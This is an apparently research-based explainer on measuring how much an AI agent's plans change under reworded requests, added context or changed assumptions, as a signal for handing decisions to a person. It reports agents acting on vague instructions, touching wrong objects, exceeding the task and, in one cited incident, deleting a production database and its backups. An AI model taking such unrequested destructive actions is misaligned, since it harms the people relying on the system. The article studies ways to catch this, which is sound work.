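# Using plan sensitivity to perturbation as a signal that an agent should defer

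## What a deferral signal has to do

Plan sensitivity to perturbation is a proposed warning signal for AI agents. An agent plans the same task several times, each time with a small change to the wording of the request, the surrounding context or the assumed state of the world. It goes ahead if the plan stays the same, but if the plan keeps changing, it stops and passes the decision to a person or a stronger model. The proposal combines research on uncertainty in language-model agents, nearly all of it from 2024 or later, with an older tradition in transport, water and energy planning, where analysts test a plan against many possible futures because they cannot predict which one will occur. These two bodies of work have developed mostly separately.

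### Agents, plans and deferral

An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by choosing actions, such as searching a folder, running a command, calling a booking system or sending a message. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) formally describes each turn as a draw from a probability distribution over actions, which depends on the log of the task so far and the latest observation. A tool or the user then returns a new observation, the log grows, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. A plan is the sequence of actions this process produces, whether proposed or already carried out. Because each action is a draw, the same request can produce different plans on different runs, and an unlucky early draw affects everything after it.

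Deferral means handing a decision to a person or a stronger model instead of acting. In the broad sense, it also includes asking a clarifying question. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) treats clarification separately, because an agent that asks a question keeps control of the task. That distinction matters for what happens after the agent stops, but the broad sense is more convenient for a signal that only indicates when to stop.

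Without such a signal, agents often guess. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 routine software operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release, and wrote each instruction in 32 versions. Some named the action and its target exactly, while others used phrases like "the old one" that fitted several candidates. Five combinations of model and agent software worked through the 2,208 prompts with no human confirmation. Among the runs in which an agent acted, between 55.8% and 67.8% touched the wrong object or went further than the task required. When agents acted on a fully named target, 67.9% of runs were safe and correct, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest references. The possible damage had almost no effect on whether agents acted, which they did in 65.5% of runs when the instruction placed the operation on a contained system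 and 64.0% when it placed it on a shared or production system.

Two of the three models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, were small, and larger models may do better. But the problem also occurs in real deployments. Ji and colleagues cite PocketOS, which made software that car-rental firms relied on. In 2026, an agent working on a task meant for a test environment reportedly deleted the company's production database and its backups.

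Asking about everything would not solve this. Ji and colleagues quote Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts, which suggests that many people have stopped reading them. Attention is also scarce. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who runs several agents at once and is only occasionally available, so questions wait in a queue. In *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with missing information, a question is worth asking only if the value of the answer outweighs the disruption of the interruption.

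An agent therefore needs a number that tends to be high on the tasks it would get wrong and low on the tasks it would get right. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider shift in this direction, from using uncertainty estimates only to grade finished answers to also using them to guide the agent during a run. The agent also needs the number early. Lin and colleagues point out that an irreversible step removes options a person could still have used, so deferral is usually most valuable before the agent takes such a step. Comparing proposed plans has an advantage here because the agent can do it before running any of them.

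### The hypothesis, and two ways it can fail

In a hypothetical case, an office manager tells an agent to "free up space on the shared drive before Monday". Before touching any files, the agent plans the task twelve times, each time from a different paraphrase of the request. Seven plans move old files to an archive, four delete them, and one compresses them in place.

All of these plans would free up space, but mistakes would be harder to undo in some than in others. Someone can restore an archived file later, but perhaps not a deleted one. It is unclear from the request whether anyone still needs the old files, which may well be why the plans differ.

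This reading rests on the hypothesis that small changes should not alter the plan if a task is clear and within the agent's ability. If so, a plan that does change is evidence that the task is unclear or beyond the agent's ability, and either would be a reason to involve a person. *LHAW* uses repeated runs in a related way. Its pipeline removes information from a task, runs the agent several times and examines the outcomes. If the agent can work out the missing detail from its surroundings, the ambiguity counts as benign.

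The hypothesis is false wherever a task has several good plans. Suppose all twelve plans archive the same files, but six begin with the video folder and six with the photographs. The plans differ, but nothing is wrong. Deferring here would waste the manager's time, and if it happened often, the manager would soon learn to ignore the signal. Oh and colleagues list this harmless variety among the field's open problems under the name "intrinsic solution multiplicity", because an observer who sees only a spread of actions cannot tell whether the agent lacks knowledge or the step has more than one right answer.

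Some differences seem to matter more than others. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models repeatedly on 19 tasks. Variation in the structure of the tool calls was associated with failure, while variation in the arguments passed to the tools showed no significant relation to correctness (r = 0.12). Nineteen tasks is a small sample, but the result suggests that choosing carefully which differences to count could keep some of the harmless variation out of the signal.

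The other failure is a stable wrong plan. The hypothesis is that clarity and ability lead to stable plans, but stability alone doesn't establish either. An agent that wrongly assumes nobody wants files older than a year might choose deletion in twelve runs out of twelve. The signal would not trigger, and the agent would delete the files. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) measured how often something like this happens in question answering. Four models each worked through 200 questions ten times, and on 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model, an agent behaved consistently but settled on a wrong answer. The true share is probably somewhat lower. Mehta checked the consistent errors on the hardest questions and attributed about 30% of them to the automatic scoring, which had rejected correct answers over small differences in form.

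A plan can also be stable because the agent pays little attention to the request. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" and left the history, the current observation and the available actions in place. The models could act or ask a clarifying question, and the missing task did not reliably stop them from acting. An agent that bases its plan on the contents of the drive would pass any paraphrase test, because rewording the manager's request would not change the input it relies on.

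### Calibration, discrimination and the acted-on share

The quality of a deferral signal depends on calibration and discrimination, which are easy to confuse. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If an agent is calibrated, 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance of success will succeed. In symbols, P(success | stated confidence = p) = p for every value p it states. Discrimination is the ability to rank failures as riskier than successes. Its usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

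Confidence scores can rank tasks perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. For example, an agent attempts ten tasks. It succeeds on six, with confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.94, and fails on four, with confidences of 0.93, 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90. Every success has a higher confidence than every failure, so the AUROC is 1, but the average confidence is 94.5% and the success rate is 60%. Conversely, Lin and colleagues note that a constant score can be perfectly calibrated and useless. An agent that reported 0.60 on each of the ten tasks would match the success rate exactly, but its scores would not help identify which four to hand over.

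The consequences appear once someone sets a threshold and lets the agent act only above it. The acted-on share is the fraction of tasks that the agent carries out instead of deferring; papers on selective prediction, the study of models that may decline to answer, call it coverage. For the ten tasks the choices look like this:

| Act if confidence is at least | Acted-on share | Failure rate among acted-on tasks |
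|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.94 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.92 | 80% | 25% |
| 0.90 | 100% | 40% |

An operator who accepts one failure in ten and trusts the scores as stated would set the threshold at 0.90 and get four failures in ten. An operator who has checked the scores against past results would set it at 0.94 and get none. Past results can therefore correct for poor calibration if the scores rank tasks correctly, but no threshold can make up for scores that don't. Real scores never rank tasks this cleanly, and lowering the failure rate usually means deferring on some tasks that the agent would have done correctly. The right threshold depends on how much harm errors and interruptions do.

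In practice, calibration and discrimination have not improved together. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and asked each agent, after it had finished a task, how confident it was. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, but not on GAIA, a set of general research and assistance tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors.

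Plan instability can at first only rank tasks by their risk of failure, and this works only if tasks with more instability fail more often. In the shared-drive case, five of the twelve plans (42%) differ from the most common one, but this does not mean the agent has a 42% chance of failing. Estimating that chance requires comparing instability with outcomes on many tasks.

### Planning without probabilities

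Comparing scores with outcomes requires a record of similar tasks, and sometimes there is none. The office has cleared this drive perhaps once before. Nobody has estimated how likely an auditor is to want the 2019 invoices, and the staff may disagree about whether losing a colleague's old drafts would matter.

Policy analysts call this kind of situation deep uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: how the system works, how likely the various possibilities are, or how to value the outcomes. An insurer, by contrast, faces ordinary risk, since it has a good idea of how many houses will burn even though it does not know which ones.

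Forecasts made under deep uncertainty can go badly wrong. Most studies for the Channel Tunnel left out competition from low-cost airlines and price cuts by ferry operators, and twenty years after its opening in 1994 the tunnel still had not carried the predicted number of passengers. In the usual approach, which Lempert calls "predict then act", analysts make a forecast and then look for the best decision given that forecast. Lempert proposes that they instead start with a candidate plan, test it under many different conditions, and revise it where it fails. In 2016, the Sacramento Area Council of Governments used this approach to test a regional transport plan against 10,000 modelled futures that differed in fuel prices, vehicle efficiency, employment and travel habits. The council could assess how the plan would perform across all of these futures without deciding which was most likely.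 A robustness metric condenses this kind of performance into one number.

For agents, this is still a borrowed idea, and it does not suit every task. A company whose agent handles thousands of similar refunds can calibrate against observed frequencies. The planners in Sacramento also had a model that computed how each future would affect their plan, and an agent working on a shared drive usually has no comparable model. The case for borrowing the idea is strongest when a task is unusual, a step is hard to undo, and the facts that would decide between plans are missing.

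### Resampling, wording and scenarios

A plan can change from run to run for different reasons, and studies of agents do not always vary the same thing. Resampling runs the agent again on an identical input, so only the random sampling differs. A wording perturbation changes the prompt or context in a way that should leave the right plan unchanged, for instance by rephrasing the request as "make some room on the team drive by Monday" or listing the same folders in a new order. A scenario perturbation changes the assumptions about the world, so the right plan may change too.

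Much of the evidence covers resampling alone. Mehta and Yagubyan both repeated identical inputs, so their results show how an agent disagrees with itself but not how it reacts to a paraphrase. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review, distinguishes the two as consistency and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues also make this distinction, and ran each task five times unchanged and also in five paraphrases. But their measure of robustness to paraphrase is a ratio of success rates, and an agent could keep its success rate while its plans changed completely. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) says that robustness studies of agents have mostly varied parts of the system, such as prompt templates and action interfaces, and seldom the user's instruction.

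The twelve plans for the shared drive came from twelve paraphrases, so the split of seven, four and one reflects both the wording and ordinary sampling noise. Twelve more runs, all using the same sentence, would help separate the two. If those plans also split roughly seven, four and one, the paraphrases would have added little variation.

Plan changes under scenario perturbations should be interpreted differently. Suppose the agent learns that last night's backup failed, and its plan changes from deleting to archiving. This is a sensible response to the new information. It shows that the choice depends on the state of the backup, so if the agent cannot check the backup itself, it should ask the manager whether the backup succeeded.

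## Choosing what to perturb

A perturbation can only reveal weaknesses related to what it changes. Rewording the office manager's request tests how the agent reads instructions, but not whether the plan depends on last night's backup. The table lists eight kinds of perturbation, from resampling to a new assumption about the world.

| Change | Variant for the shared drive | What a changed plan would suggest |
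|---|---|---|
| Resampling | "Free up space on the shared drive before Monday", run again | The agent has no settled choice even on identical input |
| Formatting | "Task: free up space on the shared drive. Deadline: before Monday." | Layout affects the choice |
| Paraphrase | "Before Monday, please make some room on the shared drive." | The choice depends on wording, or the paraphrase altered the request |
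| Reordered facts | The folder list starts with photographs instead of videos | Position in the list affects the choice |
| Irrelevant context | The canteen menu comes before the request | Unrelated text distracts the agent |
| Renamed tools or reordered fields | The tool "archive_files" becomes "store_files" | The agent relies on names more than on what the tools do |
| Missing or noisy observation | The file list has no "last opened" dates | The choice relied on those dates, and asking for them may be right |
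| Changed assumption | "Assume last night's backup failed." | The choice depends on the backup, so someone should check it |

The order reflects how much each change could alter the right plan. The effects on an agent may not follow this order, because small edits sometimes have large effects.

### Layout and wording

Every other test needs resampling as a baseline, since some plans differ through sampling noise alone. *SCHEDBench* (2026) tested models on scheduling problems written in ordinary language. Rewording a problem changed the rate of broken constraints by a median of 3.1 percentage points, but for every model except Llama 4 Maverick, this change was not clearly distinguishable from the variation between random seeds.

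The environment must also be identical across repeated runs. *PlanU* (Deng, Deng et al., 2025) distinguishes randomness in a model's sampling from randomness in its environment, such as a 20% chance that each action fails in a block-stacking world. On a live shared drive, colleagues add and move files between runs, so every run should start from the same saved snapshot.

Formatting changes usually have little effect on accuracy. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service for generating meaning-preserving edits, reports that extra whitespace lowered accuracy on 1,172 science questions by 0.34 percentage points on average, and realistic typos by 2.30. Format matters more when the agent has to write in it. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) switched function-calling tasks from JSON to XML. One agent, OpenHands running Kimi K2, fell to 0.1% accuracy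 because it wrote malformed XML, not because the requests were unclear.

Zhang and Guo (2026), in *AgentDiff*, compared wording with presentation directly. They made five variants of each question. A paraphrase and a synonym substitution changed the words that carry the content, while reordered clauses, a new layout and an inserted irrelevant sentence changed only the presentation. All five were supposed to leave the correct answer the same. The agents worked on school arithmetic, competition mathematics and questions that combine several documents. For each type of edit, Zhang and Guo counted how often the final answer differed from the agent's own answer to the original question, and then took the difference:

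Δ = average rate of changed answers (paraphrase, synonym) − average rate (reordering, formatting, distractor)

The study covered 68 combinations of model, benchmark and agent design, with 1,530 original questions and about 11,150 variants. With edit size matched, Δ averaged 19.69 percentage points and was positive in 64 of the 68 combinations.

The true gap may be much smaller. It fell to 11.10 points without the Qwen models, and a small Qwen model wrote the paraphrases while another checked them. The paraphrases also had more chances to change the question by accident, because the presentation edits followed fixed rules. A second judge model re-examined 1,486 decisions and agreed only moderately with the first (Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and Δ was positive in just 20 of 36 combinations. Zhang and Guo predicted that the gap would appear when capable models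 worked on manageable tasks, but in those conditions it averaged about one point on a new model, Qwen2.5-14B. A table in the same paper shows a positive Δ in only 14 of 28 combinations from the original panel, which is hard to reconcile with 64 of 68.

Other studies rank the edits differently. In *SCHEDBench*, reordering the constraints had a clearer effect than rewording them. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that restructuring the clauses of a classification prompt changed the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, while substituting synonyms changed them by about 3, which was not statistically significant. No single type of edit is reliably the most disruptive, so a perturbation set should contain several types.

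### Irrelevant context

By the time an agent plans, its log may hold old emails, file listings and web pages. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested how unrelated text affects individual answers. They placed about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before questions from four benchmarks and ran eight models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Each model answered each question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it (twice with each of ten texts).

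For question i, let Δᵢ be the accuracy with the added text minus the accuracy without it. The average of Δᵢ over all questions gives the change in overall accuracy. Instability is the average of |Δᵢ|, which ignores the direction of the change. If accuracy falls from 90% to 50% on one question and rises from 50% to 90% on another, overall accuracy does not move, but instability is 40 percentage points. The study also reports the average drop among the worst-affected tenth of questions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, four of the models had these results, in percentage points:

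| Model | Change in overall accuracy | Instability | Drop in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

The instability and worst-tenth figures exclude an estimate of sampling noise, which was large. GPT-5.5's raw instability was 4.6 points, and 2.2 of those would have appeared even if the added text had no effect. A deferral signal without this correction would count much ordinary randomness as sensitivity to context.

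These results come from single questions, and a plan with many steps may behave differently. Step-by-step reasoning also cut GPT-4.1's instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points. Many answers changed from wrong to right, so a changed plan shows that the agent is unsure without showing which version is better. The affected questions also differed almost completely between models (the average correlation on MMLU-Pro was 0.00). An operator therefore has to perturb the model that will do the work, because a cheaper substitute would be unstable on different tasks.

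A flip under irrelevant text may also reveal little about whether a request is clear. In GPT-5.4, the size of the change was unrelated to how ambiguous three judge models rated the question, but modestly correlated with the model's own uncertainty without the added text (rank correlation 0.21). Rewording may detect ambiguity better. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models' labels generally varied more across prompts for texts that human coders also labelled differently, though the strength and even the direction of the relationship varied by model.

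### Tools, observations and assumptions

Names can affect which tool an agent picks. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) offered five models two email tools that differed in one parameter name. The models chose the tool with the renamed "to" field 1% to 10% of the time when the new name was "recipient_id", and 35% to 51% of the time when it was "receiver". Small models can also be sensitive to misspellings. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), slight changes to the characters in tool names cut Llama 3.1 8B's rate of correct selection from 58.1% to 37.1%.

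A tool's new name has to describe it as well as the old one did. If "delete_files" became "tidy_files", the agent would lose its clearest warning that the action is destructive, and it could reasonably choose the tool more often. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) changes tool names and tool descriptions separately, which makes it easier to trace the cause of a changed plan. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025) tests field order by shuffling the parameter descriptions in a tool's documentation without changing their content.

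Missing and noisy observations change what the agent knows, but not the drive. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) removed information, added irrelevant information or inserted errors in four places: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier and the tool descriptions. They tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, using twelve altered versions of each task, one for each combination of change and place. Average scores fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a set of professional tasks, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, which covers work across many software applications. On APEX-Agents, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 5.7% of its score and DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 46.6%. Removing information from the user's request was the most damaging change on Toolathlon.

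With this kind of perturbation, an unchanged plan can be a bad sign. When Xu and colleagues removed a fact that the task needed, the agent could succeed only by asking for it. They also examined 30 runs in which DeepSeek V4 Flash failed after succeeding on the unaltered task. In those runs, it rarely questioned the altered input and often passed on wrong information without checking it. If the "last opened" dates disappear from the file list and the agent still deletes the same "unused" files, either it never needed the dates or it is guessing.

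Changed assumptions go further, because they describe a different situation. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent paying an invoice. If the usual payment route is down, an approved backup route can still pay the same supplier, so the plan should change although the task has not. If someone replaces the supplier's name, the task has changed. For the shared drive, the useful assumptions to change concern facts that the agent cannot see and that could reverse its choice, such as whether the backup worked or whether an auditor needs the 2019 invoices. A person can write a few of these, and automated search can look for others.

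### Checking that a paraphrase kept its meaning

Suppose three of the twelve paraphrases for the shared drive told the agent to "clear out" the drive, and it planned to delete files each time. Those plans follow a reasonable reading of "clear out", but they would count as instability in the score. Of the other nine plans, seven archive the files, one deletes them and one compresses them. Excluding the three "clear out" paraphrases therefore lowers the share of plans that differ from the most common one from 42% to 22%.

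Paraphrases can also hide instability. "Move old files to the archive before Monday" would probably produce the same plan every time, because it specifies what the manager left unclear. A good paraphrase of an unclear request has to be unclear in the same way. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar error in a math problem, where a generated paraphrase replaced "five pen pals and stopped writing to two" with "the remaining 3", so part of the calculation was already done. Six of the 400 paraphrases in that audit broke off mid-sentence.

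A common automatic check turns both texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when the texts are similar, and accepts any pair above a similarity threshold. Shahriyar and colleagues show why this is unsafe for agents. They set thresholds that accepted 95% of harmless edits, then tested four embedding models on email, payment, calendar and access-control tasks. The thresholds accepted 75% to 100% of edits that changed the task, such as a new payee, and rejected 24% to 45% of cases where a hostile note appeared in the record but the task stayed the same. Changing one name barely changes an embedding, and adding a harmless sentence can change it more.

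Shahriyar and colleagues specify what defines the task and check every variant against it before the agent runs. A variant must be well formed, contain only permitted edits, preserve the protected facts and the authorised outcome, and leave at least one acceptable way to finish the task. The choice of check can change the conclusion. Under one embedding threshold, Mistral appeared vulnerable to attack on all 64 test tasks, but only 26 of them had a successful attack that left the task intact.

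For the shared drive, the protected facts are the drive, the deadline and the goal of freeing space. Even rewording the deadline as "by Monday" is doubtful, since it arguably gives the agent an extra day. The list should also record what the manager left open, including whether deletion is acceptable. A variant fails if it settles any of these open points.

A model can do most of the checking. In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 compared originals and variants on a five-point scale, where 3 meant that a parameter or constraint had become ambiguous and 1 meant that the intent was lost. All 50 sampled paraphrases of user requests scored 5. These scores might reflect good paraphrases or a lenient judge, so a person should still read some of the paraphrases. To make this quicker, *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) had its paraphrasing model list every word it replaced. According to *Same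 Question, Different Answers* (2026), measurements from strictly filtered paraphrases are a lower bound, because real users vary their phrasing more.

### How much variation is normal

People also change their answers when the wording changes, so perfect stability may be too strict a standard. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave people and five language models the same reworded instructions for rating how offensive a text was and for naming the emotion in it. The human part used ten prompts per task, and ten people labelled each text under each prompt. Li and colleagues measured how far the answers moved from those given under the original prompt, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

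The average divergence was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. The higher figure for people may reflect sample size rather than greater sensitivity to wording, because Li and colleagues had only ten human answers per text and prompt but 100 from each model, and small samples differ more by chance. The standard deviation across prompts is more informative. It was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models, so human answers varied by a similar amount whatever the change, while some changes affected the models far more than others.

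New answer options affected people most. A seven-point scale, for example, significantly changed their ratings of offensiveness, while capitalised labels had no significant effect in either task. Typos and reversing the order of the options generally affected people less than the models, but both still had some effect. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues) likewise found that people's judgements depended on the order in which they saw the items. By contrast, *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues) found that people reliably ignored irrelevant instructions.

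These were labelling and language tasks, and the models Li and colleagues tested had at most 70 billion parameters, so the numbers do not show how much plans normally vary. They do suggest a way to find out. The office could show a few of the paraphrases to different colleagues and ask each what they would do. If the colleagues also split between archiving and deleting, the request is unclear and the manager should settle it. If they all choose archiving, the agent is probably at fault.

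### Building the set

A reasonable starting point for one important task is 30 plans. Twelve come from the unchanged request. Twelve more come from running six wording perturbations twice each: three paraphrases, one new format, one reordered file list and one piece of irrelevant text. The last six come from removing one observation and changing two assumptions, with each change run twice. The operator should score these six separately, because a changed plan may be correct. Tool names stay the same from task to task, so testing them once, when setting up the agent, is usually enough.

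These numbers are a judgement, but the equal split between unchanged and reworded runs follows *The Illusion of Robustness*. If an agent picks an alternative plan with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With twelve runs, that chance is 93% for a plan the agent picks 20% of the time, but only 72% for one it picks 10% of the time.

Twelve runs of each version are also too few to attribute a difference to the wording with much confidence. Suppose deletion appears in two of the twelve unchanged runs and seven of the twelve reworded ones. If wording made no difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 9% of the time. An operator who wants to measure an agent's general sensitivity should pool results from many tasks. Zhang and Guo recommend at least 30 original tasks with five variants each.

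Near-duplicates make the set look larger than it is. Three paraphrases that only swap "make room" for "make space" are close to three resamples of one request. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used prompts that were close in meaning but shared few words, and had people confirm that the prompts asked for the same thing. For the shared drive, one paraphrase could change the vocabulary, another the sentence structure and a third the level of formality. Translating the request into another language and back also adds variety. A more distant language changes the text more, so the meaning of those versions needs a closer check.

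A plan that is stable at the start may not stay stable. Zhang and Guo found that content edits usually left the agent's first action unchanged but shifted its reasoning from the second step onwards. *The Illusion of Robustness* reports almost no correlation (r = 0.08) between the questions on which ten tokens of irrelevant text disturbed GPT-5.4 and those on which 10,000 tokens did. A test result from a short prompt may therefore not hold once the log is long. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* adds that an early misreading can spread through later actions.

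The agent should therefore repeat the test just before any step that is hard to undo, and whenever an observation contradicts something the plan relied on. It keeps the completed actions fixed, perturbs the request and the latest observations, and plans only the remaining steps. On the shared drive, a good time to repeat the test would be after the agent has listed the files and before it moves or deletes any.

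## Measuring how far plans differ

The twelve plans for the shared drive fall into groups of seven, four and one because all plans that archive old files count as the same plan. If two of the seven archiving plans chose a different folder, a stricter comparison would separate them from the other five. The measured instability therefore depends on which parts of a run the operator compares, as well as on the formula.

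### What to compare

A run leaves behind tool calls, their arguments, a closing message and a changed environment. On a drive with 100 files, 30 of them old, one archiving run might look like this:

| Part of the run | Example |
|---|---|
| Tool names | list, filter, archive, report |
| Arguments of "archive" | folder = "videos", older_than = "1 year" |
| Final text | "I freed up 40 GB on the shared drive." |
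| Resulting state | 70 files on the drive, 30 in the archive |

Tool names are the easiest to compare. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) also counts a message to the user as an action. This suits deferral, because a plan that begins by asking the manager a question then counts as different from one that begins by moving files. Tool names are of little use when a single tool does everything. An agent using a command line may call the same "run command" tool to move files and to delete them, so the operator must first sort the commands by effect.

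Tool-call arguments need to be normalized before they are compared, since "1 year" and "365 days" mean the same thing. The final text is the least useful part to compare. In Yagubyan's study, fewer than 5% of final responses matched exactly, even when the tool sequences were identical. Comparing the meaning of the messages helps only partly, because the closing message is the agent's account of its work, and "I freed up 40 GB" would be true whether the agent archived the files or deleted them.

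The resulting state is closest to what the manager cares about. The customer-service benchmark τ²-bench grades many of its tasks by replaying a run's tool calls in a fresh copy of the database and comparing the resulting database's hash (a short fingerprint of the data) with the hash of the correct result. An operator could compare two runs in the same way, but would need a safe copy of the drive. A hash also shows only whether two states are identical, so one differing timestamp would make two equivalent runs look different.

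Where no copy exists, a model can judge whether two runs reach the same outcome. Bouchard and Chauhan used Gemini Flash-Lite for this and told it to ignore differences in wording, retries and the order of tool calls. They checked its verdicts on 1,365 pairs of runs. Of the pairs it labelled equivalent, 88% were equivalent, and it correctly labelled 93% of all equivalent pairs. But the check counted a pair as equivalent if both runs reached the correct database state and as different if only one did, so it did not test whether the judge can distinguish two different wrong outcomes.

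### Counting distinct plans

Once the operator has decided what counts as the same plan, the simplest measure is the share of runs that produce the most common one. If pₖ is the share of runs that produce plan k, then:

top share = max pₖ

For the shared drive this is 7/12, or 0.58. Mehta applies the same formula to final answers. The 0.58 estimate is rough because it comes from only twelve runs. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.3 to 0.8.

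The top share ignores how the remaining runs divide. Entropy includes them:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Entropy is 0 when all runs agree and log₂ n when all n runs differ, which is 3.58 bits for twelve runs. The shared-drive plans have an entropy of 1.28 bits. A split of seven and five would have the same top share but an entropy of only 0.98 bits. Seven matching plans and five unique ones would also have that top share, but an entropy of 1.95 bits. Because the maximum grows with the number of runs, entropies are comparable only between tasks with the same number of runs.

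Both measures treat any two distinct plans as equally different, so adding one read-only step to a plan counts as much as replacing it with a plan that deletes everything.

### Distances between plans

A distance allows for partial similarity. In the shared-drive case, the three plans are:

- archive: list, filter, archive, report
- delete: list, filter, delete, report
- compress: list, compress, report

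Edit distance, also known as Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer sequence keeps the result between 0 and 1:

d(s, s′) = edits(s, s′) / max(|s|, |s′|)

Turning "archive" into "delete" takes one substitution in a four-step plan, so the distance is 0.25. Turning "archive" into "compress" takes two edits because the filter step also disappears, so the distance is 0.5.

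Jensen–Shannon divergence compares how often each action occurs and ignores the order. If P and Q are the action frequencies of two plans and M is their average, then:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(a) log₂[P(a)/M(a)] + ½ Σ Q(a) log₂[Q(a)/M(a)]

A simpler alternative, which Bouchard and Chauhan call action-set consistency, divides the number of actions that two plans share by the number that appear in either. Subtracting the result from 1 gives a distance. The step of first divergence is the first position where two sequences differ.

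Twelve runs form 66 pairs, and the measures give these values:

| Pair of plans | Number of pairs | Edit distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Action-set distance | First different step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same plan | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Archive and delete | 28 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 3 |
| Archive and compress | 7 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Delete and compress | 4 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 2 |
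| Average over all pairs | 66 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.27 | |

Bouchard and Chauhan tested how well such measures predict failure. Action-set overlap and the judge's verdicts most often ranked highest, but no measure ranked highest for every model and set of tasks. Comparing only the first action was nearly useless on τ²-bench because that action was usually a message to the user.

Measuring both the frequency and the order of actions can show what kind of change occurred. Raj and colleagues made coding agents fetch each problem description from an issue tracker instead of reading it in the prompt. For OpenHands with Kimi K2, similarity was 0.931 for action frequencies but 0.549 for order, where 1 means identical. The agent used much the same tools in a different sequence, and its accuracy fell to about 25%.

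Rabanser and colleagues report a similar pattern across 15 models, which chose similar actions from run to run but varied the order. Part of this pattern follows from the formulas, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two sequences' action frequencies is never larger than the sequences' normalised edit distance. By these measures, frequencies are therefore always at least as consistent as order, so only the size of the gap is informative.

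Research on automated planning compared plans in similar ways before language-model agents existed. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2011) describes how to offer users a varied set of plans when their preferences are unknown. It measures the distance between plans by their actions, by the states they pass through, or by their causal links, which record that one action produces something a later action needs. The result depends on the measure used. Two plans in the paper's example have no actions in common, so their action distance is the maximum of 1, but their state distance is only 0.72 (or 0.5 under a different rule for plans of unequal length). Computing action distance requires only the plans, while state distance also requires a simulator and causal-link distance requires a formal description of the domain.

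State distance also depends on what the state includes. If it records where each of the 100 files is and in what form, archiving and deleting have a distance of 0.30, because 70 of the 100 files recorded in either state are in the same condition in both. Archiving and compressing are further apart, at 0.46, because both states include the 30 old files but in different places and forms. If the state records only which files the staff can still recover, archiving and compressing have a distance of 0, and deleting is 0.30 from both.

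### Separating rewording from sampling noise

To separate the effect of rewording from ordinary sampling noise, Raj and colleagues compare distances between groups of runs with distances within each group. In terms of distances, their statistic is:

2 × (average distance between unchanged and reworded runs) − (average distance among unchanged runs) − (average distance among reworded runs)

If rewording has no effect, this statistic averages zero over many tasks. In the earlier example, two of twelve unchanged runs and seven of twelve reworded runs delete files. If the others all archive them, the average edit distance is 0.139 between the groups, 0.076 among the unchanged runs and 0.133 among the reworded ones, so the statistic is 0.069. Raj and colleagues average the statistic over many tasks and test whether the result is above zero. For the test, they replace edit distance with a smoother,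 related measure, because ordinary edit distance is not guaranteed to have the mathematical properties the test needs.

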